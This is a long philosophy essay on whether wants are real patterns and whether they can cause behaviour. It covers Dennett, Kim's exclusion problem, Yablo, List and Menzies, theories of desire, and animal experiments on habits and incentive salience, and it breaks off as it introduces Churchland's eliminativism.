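Two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose Jones says Nora wants tea, which takes 10 bits to state and leaves ten exceptions in 100 choices. Brown has a more complicated theory about tea, juice and the weather, which takes 28 bits to state but leaves only five exceptions. Specifying the exceptions takes about another 29 bits for Brown and 47 for Jones, so each total is about 57 bits. Brown will say he has found order in what Jones dismisses as noise, and Jones will say his theory is much easier to use. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and that choosing between them is a practical matter.

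That is easy to accept about drinks, but in *Real Patterns* Dennett also applies it to a prediction of suicide. Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman named Ella with great success for many years. They sometimes disagree, and each is sometimes right. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, this doesn't show that Brown's interpretation was better overall, because Jones can count it as one of the exceptions he always expected. There may be no deeper fact about which of them had described what she really believed and wanted.

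Dennett and Davidson disagree here. Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes whether the forecast is for frost or a thaw.

It is hard to believe that there was no fact about whether Ella wanted to die. Dennett concedes that, in the last moments, a close look at the details would have favoured Brown, and that enough detail might have done so earlier. He says using this evidence means giving up the intentional stance for a lower one. But that describes the interpreters' method, and Ella's brain was part of her all along. The case shows that behaviour may not settle what someone wants, but to show that nothing does, Dennett would also need to rule out facts about her brain.

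Dennett may not need many such cases. In *True Believers* he calls radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings, because people do so much that rival interpretations rarely fit all of it. Similarly, he says, the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated decipherings. Richer connections to the world also leave less room for rival interpretations. A simple thermostat's internal state could equally control the level of water in a tank, but if the thermostat could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be hard to interpret that state as about anything but the temperature of a room.

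### Does anyone have to be looking?

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to predict it. This seems to lead to a regress. An interpreter wants to predict things, and that want would need another interpreter, and so on.

Dennett's later work avoids this. In 1981 he says that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective matter. By 1991 he requires only that a shorter description *could* exist for a pattern to be real, so the first creature that wanted something could have done so without anyone interpreting it. Bennett thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is.

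James Ladyman and Don Ross go further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), holding that everything that exists is a real pattern, including the objects physicists study. On their account, a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data already collected. It must also track something about the world that observers at some physically possible perspective, occupied or not, would otherwise miss, and do so more efficiently than a full listing would. If they are right, wants are no less real for being patterns, because everything real is a pattern. But orbits are real patterns on this account too, so it supports the reality of wants without explaining what makes a pattern a want.

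Gładziejewski argues that brains learn about the world by compressing what the senses deliver. For example, a brain can use the single assumption that there is a door ahead to predict a rectangular shape, the sound of a knock and the resistance to a push. Patterns are relative to observers in that a brain's needs and limits determine which ones it looks for, but the brain can't choose which ones are there, because a bad guess leads to prediction errors.

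He accepts the surprising consequence that if a computer fed a disembodied brain the same signals that Nora receives, the doors in that brain's world would be as real as hers, because the signals would contain the same patterns. This may be tolerable for doors, but it is awkward for wants. "Hamlet wants revenge" compresses what an audience sees and hears for several hours, yet the actor may not want revenge at all. Dennett could reply that the pattern breaks down when the actor goes home. That seems right, but it means that a want has to be a pattern in what the person does and would do, not just in what observers happen to sense.

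### Interpreting oneself

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Koch argues that we learn our own wants by interpretation, with one part of the mind taking the intentional stance toward the rest. Nora doesn't have to watch herself walk to the kitchen to find out that she wants tea, but on Koch's view her sense of knowing this without interpretation is an illusion. Koch suggests that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, receives signals about value from a deeper region called the striatum and builds a model of the whole system as an agent with goals. Nora's experience of wanting tea would be part of that model. The wants we feel would then be no different in kind from the wants we ascribe to other people.

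Gładziejewski gives a similar account of the self, in which the brain can predict many of its signals more efficiently by assuming that they share one lasting cause, "me". For example, pressing a key produces a feeling in the fingertips, and skipping breakfast produces hunger.

The regress need not return here, because the part of the brain that builds the model can do so without wanting anything, just as a program can compress photographs without wanting smaller files. The suggestion about the neocortex and striatum is speculative, as Koch acknowledges.

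Koch also concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and says that a system stops looking like one once somebody fully understands its mechanism. Dennett resisted this conclusion. The Martians he imagines understand the mechanism completely, but he thinks they still miss something real.

The argument about self-interpretation doesn't require it either. Even if people discover their wants by interpreting themselves, those wants may already exist. Someone who has been snapping at her colleagues all morning may conclude that she wants lunch, and be right that she has wanted it for the past hour. In Koch's own account, the model is built from signals already in the brain, and it could represent them well or badly.

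## Can a want cause anything if physics is complete?

A want could be real and still do nothing, just as a cyclist's shadow is real but doesn't move the bicycle. Someone who snaps at her colleagues may think she did it because she had wanted lunch all morning, but a neuroscientist could in principle trace every word she said to her brain, nerves and muscles without mentioning that she wanted lunch. According to *epiphenomenalism*, the brain causes all wants, and they cause nothing. The best-known modern argument that seems to lead to this view comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim.

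### Sid and the hill

Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to see the view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents Kim's argument as a clash between four principles. Applied to Sid, they are roughly these:

1. Sid's want causes him to climb.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (*completeness*). The movement of Sid's legs therefore has one, in the activity of his brain and nerves.
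3. Sid's want is not the same thing as that activity (*irreducibility*).
4. In Kim's words, "No single event can have more than one sufficient cause" at a given time, unless the event is genuinely overdetermined (*exclusion*).

If the brain activity is enough to move Sid's legs and the want is something other than that activity, the exclusion principle implies that the want doesn't cause the movement.

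A house fire is overdetermined if someone drops a match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof, and we can ask whether the lightning alone would have burned the house down. Sid's climb doesn't seem to be like this. List and Menzies point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that such questions make little sense when one supposed cause depends on the other. If Sid's brain activity guarantees his want, we can't ask what he would have done with the same brain activity and no want. A dualist can ask this, but would have to accept that two independent processes happen to move Sid's legs together every time he takes a step.

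The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives two main reasons to believe that physics is complete. Physicists have explained a huge range of events without needing a separate mental cause, so they probably won't need one to explain the movement of Sid's legs. And a mind that pushed on the brain from outside would seem to add energy to it, violating conservation of energy. The energy argument is weaker than it looks because, as C. D. Broad suggested in 1925, a mind might only redistribute the energy already in the brain.

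According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism* (2023), Kim assumed that there are mental causes, and so rejected *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that wants depend entirely on physical states without being identical to them.

Denying that wants cause anything raises two problems. First, a student may want both to impress the teacher and to know the answer, yet ask a question only because of the second want. If neither want causes anything, it is hard to say what "because" means here. Second, the denial conflicts with the selected-effect account, which says that hunger spread because it made animals eat. An epiphenomenalist can reply to the second problem that selection favoured the brain activity that made animals eat, and hunger came along with it.

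### Is the want part of the physics?

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Physics* traces a similar puzzle about free will to a bad mental diagram, in which "Me" and "Physics" are separate causes competing to determine the future. In that diagram, if physics determines everything, nothing is left for "Me" to determine. Yudkowsky instead puts "Me" inside "Physics". On this view, asking whether Sid or his brain decided to climb is as silly as asking whether a hand or its fingers, thumb and palm picked up a cup. The mistake about Sid is easier to make because nobody can see atoms making up a person. Yudkowsky adds that choosing and planning *require* a lawful world, since Sid couldn't plan a walk if nothing reliably followed from anything else.

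The same correction suggests an answer to Kim. If Sid's want is the brain activity that moves his legs, there is only one cause, so the exclusion principle does not rule out the want as a cause.

But being part of physics isn't enough to make a want a cause of Sid's climb. The colour of his hat is part of physics too, and it does nothing to get him up the hill. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to treat physics as a rival to wants, but he doesn't say which part of the physics is the want, or whether its being a want matters to the climb.

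Multiple realisation makes it harder to say which part. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a human and a shark can both be hungry for fish although their neural activity differs. If hunger for fish were identical to the human kind of activity, sharks couldn't have it. Neural activity can also vary within one life. A woman may have believed since she was three that Cheerios are delicious, although the neural basis of that belief has changed.

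An identity theorist can make the weaker claim that Sid's wanting the view this morning was one particular event in his brain. Other events could then be the same kind of want in other people, or in Sid next week. But a brick that is both red and heavy breaks a window because of its weight, not its colour. Similarly, the event in Sid's brain may move his legs because of its electrical properties, not because it is a want for the view. The exclusion problem would then arise again for properties.

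### A pigeon that pecks at red

An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo casts doubt on the exclusion principle itself. Someone trains a pigeon to peck only at red things, then shows her a crimson patch, and she pecks. The patch's being crimson was enough to make her peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red did nothing. That seems wrong. If anything, "she pecked because it was crimson" is the misleading explanation, because it suggests that she would have ignored a scarlet patch.

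Yablo argues that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, containing enough to bring it about and nothing unnecessary. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, one candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Redness screens off crimson, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Similarly, Sid's want may screen off the details of his neurons.

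Yablo supports this by treating a mental state as part of the physical state, in the way that driving home is part of speeding home. A whole and its part don't compete as causes. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that brain states are not related to mental states as crimson is to red. For example, nothing can be crimson and scarlet all over, but the different physical states that can underlie a mental state don't have to exclude one another. So the pigeon is a good counterexample to the exclusion principle, but more argument is needed to show that wants can be causes in the same way.

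James Woodward's approach, which doesn't depend on the comparison with colours, starts from an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls commonsensical: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E. The right way is an *intervention*, which changes C without affecting E by some other route. Turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring rain, so the needle doesn't cause the weather. But if a friend talks Sid out of wanting the view, Sid stays at home. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that a property can be a cause in this sense even if it depends on other properties and isn't identical to them.

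Critics reply that nobody can change Sid's want without changing his brain. The friend's intervention therefore changes his neurons too, and perhaps the neurons alone caused what he did. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) raise this objection in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* and reject Woodward's suggestion that the rules for interventions should be looser in such cases. But the looser rules don't seem like special pleading, because we still say that warmth melted the ice even though nobody can warm a room while leaving every molecule moving as before.

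Gebharter (2024) proposes that a physical state makes a mental state probable without guaranteeing it. Wants could then vary separately from the brain, but two people in exactly the same physical state might want different things, which most physicalists would find hard to accept.

### Three ways to want a view

List and Menzies make the idea of a difference-maker exact. Write $A \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} B$ for "if A were the case, B would be the case", which is true if B holds in all the A-situations most similar to the actual one. Then the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if

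$$F \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg F \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G .$$

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would have left the patient ill, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because 200 mg would also have worked.

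Suppose any of three patterns of neural activity would give Sid the want. This morning the pattern was $N_1$, but if a few neurons had fired slightly earlier or later, it would have been $N_2$ or $N_3$.

| Activity in Sid's brain | Does he want the view? | Does he climb? |
|---|---|---|
| $N_1$ (what actually happened) | Yes | Yes |
| $N_2$ | Yes | Yes |
| $N_3$ | Yes | Yes |
| None of these | No | No |

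Let $W$ be the want and $C$ the climb. The want passes both parts of the test:

$$W \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} C \ \text{ is true},\qquad \neg W \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} \neg C \ \text{ is true}.$$

The neural pattern passes only one:

$$N_1 \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} C \ \text{ is true},\qquad \neg N_1 \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} \neg C \ \text{ is false}.$$

If Sid had not had $N_1$, he would have had $N_2$ or $N_3$, so he would still have wanted the view and climbed. He would have stayed at home if he had not wanted the view. So although $N_1$ was sufficient for the climb, as completeness requires, the want made the difference to whether he climbed. Here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of Kim's conclusion.

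List and Menzies use a real example from Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was 67.5% accurate, where guessing would give 12.5%. Very different sequences of spikes can produce the same firing rate, so the monkey's intention could have stayed the same even if the sequence of spikes had been different.

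But a firing rate is a neural property too. The monkey experiments suggest that a coarse description of the neurons can identify the cause better than a detailed one, but calling that cause an intention is a further step. The same problem arises in Sid's case, because "$N_1$ or $N_2$ or $N_3$" passes the test whenever his want does.

Yablo's answer comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Quine thought the physiological states that would count as this want were "a gerrymandered range", which no manageable anatomical description could pick out. If so, the want unites them, much as placing an order united the stockbrokers' movements that Dennett's Martians couldn't group. Neuroscientists would have to find out whether wants really are so scattered in the brain. If a simple neural description did fit all the cases, it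 could equally well be a discovery about what the want is.

### When the neurons make the difference

The want doesn't always make the difference. Suppose $N_2$ and $N_3$ would also have made Sid want the view, but he would have stayed on the sofa. Either could easily have occurred, so it is no longer true that Sid would climb if he wanted the view. In this case $N_1$ made the difference rather than the want. List and Menzies compare this to a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson, which won't peck at a patch just because it is red.

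The result also depends on which effect we ask about. Even if all three patterns lead to the climb, perhaps only $N_1$ makes a certain fibre in Sid's left calf contract first. In that case his want made the difference to whether he climbed, while $N_1$ made the difference to exactly how his leg moved. This partly explains why a neuroscientist and a friend can both seem to have the right explanation of what he did.

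Sometimes the want and the brain state both make the difference to the same effect. Suppose only $N_1$ leads to climbing, and Sid could have had $N_2$ or $N_3$ only after some unlikely brain injury. In situations much like the actual one, wanting the view and having $N_1$ always occur together, and when they do, he climbs. If he had lacked either, he wouldn't have climbed. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle, restated for difference-makers, is true of some systems and false of others, so philosophers can't settle whether it holds just by thinking about the concept of a cause.

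Whether $N_1$ made a difference depends on which situations count as similar. If Sid's morning is compared only with mornings when he didn't want the view, $N_1$ made a difference too. List and Menzies say that the right comparison varies with context, and that in sciences above physics people usually expect a causal claim to hold even if the underlying details change slightly. That seems true of how people talk, but Kim could fairly ask why that should determine what causes what.

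The test also has trouble with back-up causes, which List and Menzies set aside. If Sid had not wanted the view, he might have climbed the hill for exercise. His want for the view would then fail the test, even though it was the reason he went.

### Producing a movement and explaining it

Kim replies that by causation he means generation or production, which he calls "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". On this view, $N_1$ produces the movement of Sid's legs through a particular series of spikes and chemical releases. What would have happened with $N_2$ may help us *explain* the climb, but it didn't produce the movement.

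List and Menzies complain that nobody has said clearly what production is. If production only means that the cause guarantees the effect, it isn't causation. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't the reason. They add that researchers use randomised trials, for example, to look for difference-makers.

The pill example refutes one definition of production, but Kim doesn't have to accept that definition. He could say that energy or force has to pass from the cause to the effect. It passes from Sid's nerves to his muscles, but not from the pill to the man's not being pregnant.

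Production creates a different problem for Kim. Neurons consist of molecules, which consist of smaller things. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask what would stop someone who has replaced wants with neurons from replacing neurons with quantum fields. If all production takes place at the lowest level, then $N_1$ doesn't produce the climb either, and hearts don't pump blood. That wouldn't prove that wants produce anything, but they would have the same status as neurons and hearts.

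Difference-making may be enough to pass the efficacy test. "Sid climbed because he wanted the view" can be true even though physics explains every movement of his legs. But the test doesn't show which systems have wants. The level of phosphate on *E. coli*'s CheY protein can make a difference to the bacterium's tumbling without our having to call that level a want. Many arrangements of molecules produce the same level, so the level can make a difference when the exact arrangement doesn't.

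### Causes outside the skin

Wants may also fail to cause anything if what someone wants depends on things outside them. On the selected-effect account, Davidson wants food and Swampman doesn't, because only Davidson has ancestors. Yet both walk to the refrigerator, and the internal state they share seems to explain why. Davidson's history seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Yablo considers a version of this problem where someone reaches for water and a duplicate on another planet reaches for a different liquid that seems just like water. He argues that proportionality doesn't rule out the desire for water as a cause, because the test is only whether a cause is more proportional than its own parts and the wholes it belongs to. Ruling out the desire would take a much stronger rule, that a cause must be more proportional to its effect than every other candidate.

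Such a rule would eliminate nearly everything. Yablo supposes that there are $n$ candidates, and that each has a one-in-four chance of surviving comparison with any one rival. If these chances are independent, the probability that none survives is

$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac14\right)^{n-1}\right)^{n},$$

which is 56% for two candidates, 82% for three and 94% for four. The numbers are only illustrative, but they make it hard to believe that causes must meet this standard.

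The reply shows that a want's relations to the outside world don't automatically disqualify it as a cause, but not that ancestral history affects anyone's behaviour now. A selected-effect theorist would more naturally answer that the history explains why Davidson has a mechanism that takes him to food, while the mechanism's present state explains why he is walking.

### Looking for room in physics

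Some theorists think an agent has to do more than make a difference at a higher level. If a want inside Sid causes the climb, they say, Sid himself seems not to cause it. Potter and Mitchell defend *agent causation*, the idea that a whole organism can have causal power that isn't reducible to that of its parts. Their eight conditions for it include that the organism keeps itself going, starts its own activity and has parts so interdependent that no single one controls the rest. Even in *E. coli*, the cell's metabolic state alters how it responds to a chemical, so they resist treating the chemotaxis pathway alone as the cause of its swimming.

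Multiple realisation is another of Potter and Mitchell's conditions. A neuron may fire if enough signals arrive within a short time, whatever their exact timing, so many patterns of input have the same effect. Potter and Mitchell argue that the cause is what these patterns mean to the receiving neuron. Evolution and learning have set up the neurons to respond this way, so they think an organism can act for reasons.

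They also require low-level indeterminacy. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for what a system will do next, and they think this leaves "causal slack" for higher-level organisation to use. But philosophers can restate completeness to allow for chance, as the claim that earlier physical events fix the *probability* of every physical event. Suppose the complete physical state of Sid and his surroundings gives him a 70% chance of climbing. If he would climb in about 70% of exact repetitions, his want adds nothing to the odds that physics already gave. A want that raised the figure to 90% would mean that quantum theory gives the wrong probabilities for what people do.

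To get agent causation from indeterminacy, then, Potter and Mitchell would have to show that physical states leave even the probabilities open, and that organisation settles them. They don't claim this, and the physics they describe doesn't suggest it. They would also have to rule out deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics. Their argument from multiple realisation is better, and it doesn't need chance, since every line of the table about Sid could be true in a deterministic world. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) also argues that modern physics doesn't support the view that the past fixes our choices in advance. That bears on whether Sid could have stayed at home, but not on whether his want made a difference.

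Ohmura and colleagues think that tightly connected parts are not enough for agent causation. An average can't change unless the things it averages change, so a change in the average can't come first and cause theirs. They propose that an agent has several such higher-level quantities and a sequence that determines how they combine. In their view, this sequence can follow its own laws and direct the lower level by feedback without breaking any physical law. To apply this to a brain, they would have to say where the sequence is stored. If Sid's neurons store it, a complete description of his neurons already includes it, and if nothing physical stores it, physics may not be complete.

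Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, accept that a purpose should make a physical difference. Under their proposed "Participation Criterion", behaviour directed at an end must in principle be measurably different from behaviour that isn't, and physiology must not already explain the difference. Deacon's autogen fails this criterion because its chemistry is the same whether or not anyone describes it as having a purpose.

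Froese and colleagues base their own theory on three axioms: an agent's motivations make a difference to the material basis of behaviour, nobody can measure how they do it, and the material basis doesn't fully determine the behaviour. A scientist could, however, measure a burst of extra unpredictability, which they call an "irruption". The body amplifies these bursts, and its organisation turns them into suitable behaviour. Under Dennett's test, a want was real if it made a record of someone's choices shorter, whereas Froese and colleagues expect motivation to make a record of the underlying physiology longer. Both could be true because the two records are of different things.

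Froese and colleagues call parts of the theory speculative. To support it, they would have to show that a person's brain becomes less predictable when the person strives for something, and that heat, chemical noise and unmeasured neural activity don't account for the change. This would be very difficult, because the theory also implies that nobody can trace the extra noise back to a motivation. Even if they succeeded, the noise wouldn't explain much about Sid, because a burst of randomness is no more about a view than about exercise. On their theory, his body's organisation gets him up the hill.

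Their criterion may also be too strict. By the same standard, temperature would make no difference to whether an egg cooks, because the motion of the molecules already accounts for the cooking.

Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who tried to exclude the marble in the bowl) makes the most ambitious proposal. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that physics and natural selection probably can't explain how consciousness, reason and value came to exist. He suggests that nature may contain teleological laws, which make some events more likely because they lead toward certain outcomes, such as life. These laws would have no designer or intention behind them, and they would not reduce to ordinary laws.

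Nagel recognises that a law favouring the appearance of life would require the ordinary laws of physics to leave more than one future open. It would also require the steps toward life to happen more often than we would expect from those laws alone. Chemists could in principle look for such a bias by running the same reactions many times and counting how often the products move toward something that copies itself. Nagel offers no such measurement. He argues that the alternatives are inadequate, and many biologists and philosophers disagree. Such a law would also leave most of the problem about wants unsolved, since it wouldn't explain why Sid wants to see the view and his neighbour would rather stay in bed.

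## Does the brain contain anything that is a want?

Sid climbed the hill and his neighbour stayed in bed, so presumably something in their brains differed. If wants affect what people do, neuroscientists ought to be able to find the brain states that are wants. But reflexes, habits, moods and beliefs also affect what people do, so neuroscientists first need to know what a brain state has to do to count as a want.

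### Acting, reinforcing and learning

According to the most widely held theory, a want is a disposition to act. In Michael Smith's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people want something if they are disposed to do whatever they *believe* is likely to bring it about. If Janet wants a yellow mango, she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. A tendency to stutter doesn't count as a want because it doesn't depend on any such belief.

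This theory explains what a person wants, and how she can fail to get it, without mentioning purposes. Janet wants whatever her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. If she goes to the fridge believing there is a mango in it, and the fridge is empty, she doesn't get what she wants. But the theory assumes that her beliefs already have content, so a naturalist still has to explain how a brain state can be about mangoes.

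It may also count too much as wanting. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player so nervous that his belief that serving a certain way will cause a double fault makes him serve that way. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* retells Warren Quinn's story of "Radioman", who turns on radios although he sees nothing good in having them on and doing so serves none of his other concerns. The tennis player surely doesn't want to double fault, and it is odd to say that Radioman wants the radios on.

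Fred Dretske started from learning instead, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a thirsty rat presses a lever and gets water. Thirst is a want for water, on his account, because of its part in what the rat learns:

1. While the rat is thirsty, getting water makes it more likely to repeat what it has just done. Psychologists say that water *reinforces* the behaviour.
2. The rat happens to press the lever, and water arrives.
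3. The water strengthens a connection in the rat's brain, so that thirst and the sight of the lever together lead to pressing.
4. From then on, thirst makes the rat press, and it does so because pressing led to water in the past.

The want is for whatever reinforces behaviour while the animal is in that state, and pressing fails if no water comes. This is like a selected-effect function, with the animal's own learning in place of its ancestors' success. Dretske explained beliefs in a similar way. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system comes to cause pecking because it correlates with red pellets, and on Dretske's view that is how the state comes to represent them.

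It is harder to say what reinforces behaviour. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive an electric current in certain parts of their brains. If the real reinforcer is a signal inside the brain, Dretske's theory seems to imply that rats only ever want that signal.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Suppose Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game. When her brain represents the team as having won, it releases dopamine, a chemical signal that changes the connections between neurons. She wants the win that her brain represents, not the dopamine. If a friend tells her, wrongly, that Ohio State won, her brain releases dopamine and she is delighted, but she hasn't got what she wanted. The theory also fits a father who wants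 his children to do well after his death, since he can represent their doing well even though he will never observe it.

Computer scientists use a similar signal, and Butlin gives the usual formula:

$$\delta = R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of the action just taken, $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the stored value of the best action now available, and $\gamma$ discounts future value. Suppose a rat goes through a door into a room with a lever. Going through the door brings no water and has no stored value yet, but pressing the lever has a stored value of 0.8. If $\gamma=0.9$, then $\delta=0+0.72-0=0.72$, and the rat becomes more likely to go through the door again. In this way, credit for the water passes back to earlier actions. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like $\delta$.

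| | What makes Nora's state a want for tea | When she doesn't get what she wants | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | It disposes her to do what she believes will get her tea | What she does brings no tea | Radioman |
| Dretske | While she is in it, tea reinforces what she does | No tea comes | Rats that press for an electric current |
| Schroeder | Representing herself as having tea drives her learning | She has no tea, whatever her brain represents | A creature that can't move or feel |

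Schroeder has to accept the last case. On his theory, a creature that could never move or feel anything might still want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. He also needs a separate account of how brain states represent things, though he could use one like Dretske's.

### Food that made a rat ill

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food. Or the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing, because food strengthened that link in the past. Normally a rat of either kind would behave in the same way. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell them apart, called *outcome devaluation*. *Investigating habits* describes the design of an early experiment:

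1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenters give it the food together with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick, so it comes to dislike the food.
3. They return it to the lever, but pressing now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from the results.

If the lever merely triggers pressing, a rat that no longer likes the food should press as much as before, because nothing has weakened the link between the lever and pressing. If the rat presses to get the food, it should press less. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 rewards did press less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Their pressing had become a habit, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes as a behaviour performed without the goal in mind.

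*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a version of the experiment that rules out another explanation for the rats' behaviour, that an upset stomach makes them less active in general. Before each test, mice spent 45 minutes drinking a flavoured liquid, which was the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever on one day and a different flavour on another. They drank about as much each time, but those with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever had delivered.

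An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the reward is devalued isn't always acting from habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced pressing in rats with 16 training sessions but not in rats with 31, as expected. It also made no difference to rats with only two or eight. When the researchers offered an unfamiliar lever beside the old one, the rats with 31 sessions clearly preferred the old one, but those with two or eight did not. These less trained rats seem not to have settled on an action yet, let alone formed a habit.

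The test can also fail because the devaluation was too weak. For example, someone who has had a large lunch may still want a biscuit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers may then mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a change in an animal's body doesn't always change how hard it works for food. Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food and tested them when they were full. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. The rats apparently had to learn from experience how much the food was worth to them in each condition.

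Butlin argued in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) that desires differ sharply from basic drives such as the drive for food, which is a problem for anyone who treats hunger as the plainest example of a want. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he considers this distinction an advantage over Schroeder's theory. On this view, the want that moves a rat to seek food depends on the value it has learned to give the food, and hunger helped it learn that value.

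### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

Some motivation changes much faster. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, kept rats in a chamber with two levers that slid in and out of the walls. A tube put sugar water into the rat's mouth when one lever appeared, and a solution of about 9% salt, more than twice as salty as the sea, when the other did. The rat got the liquid no matter what it did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to shrink away from the salt lever.

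Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that made them short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. The tube delivered nothing during this test, and salt that strong had always disgusted them before.

The formula for $\delta$ can't explain this by itself. Suppose the salt lever had a stored value of $-1$. The formula changes a stored value only after something happens, so the value should still have been $-1$ when the lever appeared. The shortage also couldn't have just made the rats respond more strongly to everything, since doubling $-1$ gives $-2$. The rats' brains must have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies lacked. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes a model of this. It also describes earlier experiments in which experimenters had mixed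 a sour or bitter taste with salt. The first time the rats were short of sodium, they drank a liquid with that taste even though it contained no salt.

Berridge calls this kind of motivation *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks. It makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and attention-grabbing. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict. Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current state, just as warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold.

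"Wanting" is separate from "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward. Researchers measure liking in rats by their facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their reward system make no effort to eat and will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues. The reverse can happen in drug addiction, where cravings grow stronger while the drug gives less pleasure. This is evidence against Carolyn Morillo's theory that wants are episodes of pleasure and that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine.

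Dopamine may not drive every appetite in the same way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports the effects of blocking dopamine receptors in rats' nucleus accumbens, a region central to the usual account of "wanting". The rats' appetite for salt didn't change, although the drug did affect how much water they drank. Shutting down the whole region did reduce their motivation for salt.

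"Wanting" does poorly on the content test. The rats gnawed a metal lever that contained no salt, and gnawing it had never brought them any. One could say that they wanted salt and went to the nearest thing connected with it, or that they wanted the lever. Neither description fits the theory that a want disposes an animal to do what it believes will work.

Berridge's term also leaves out many ordinary wants. He distinguishes "wanting" from cognitive wanting, in which someone has a definite goal in mind and some idea of how to reach it. Nora may want to visit her sister next spring without feeling pulled by any cue. Someone may also want pi to be a rational number, though there could hardly be an incentive cue for that. A smoker may feel a pull at the sight of a lighter while wanting, in the cognitive sense, to quit.

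In *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire*, Peter Carruthers (2025) concludes that the ordinary word "desire" covers two very different kinds of mental state, goals and intentions in one group and emotion-like desires in the other. He adds in *Pleasure and Desire* that many philosophers fail to distinguish them. If he is right, what people call a want is not a single kind of brain state. Wants can still exist, just as jade exists even though mineralogists found that the word "jade" covers two different minerals.

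### Wants and phlogiston

Paul Churchland concludes that there are no wants. He argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that when we explain people by their beliefs and wants, we are using a theory, usually called folk psychology. One of its laws is that people who want something tend to do what they believe will get it. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and later decided that there was no such substance rather than discovering what it really was. Churchland expects neuroscientists to reject wants in the same way, for three reasons.

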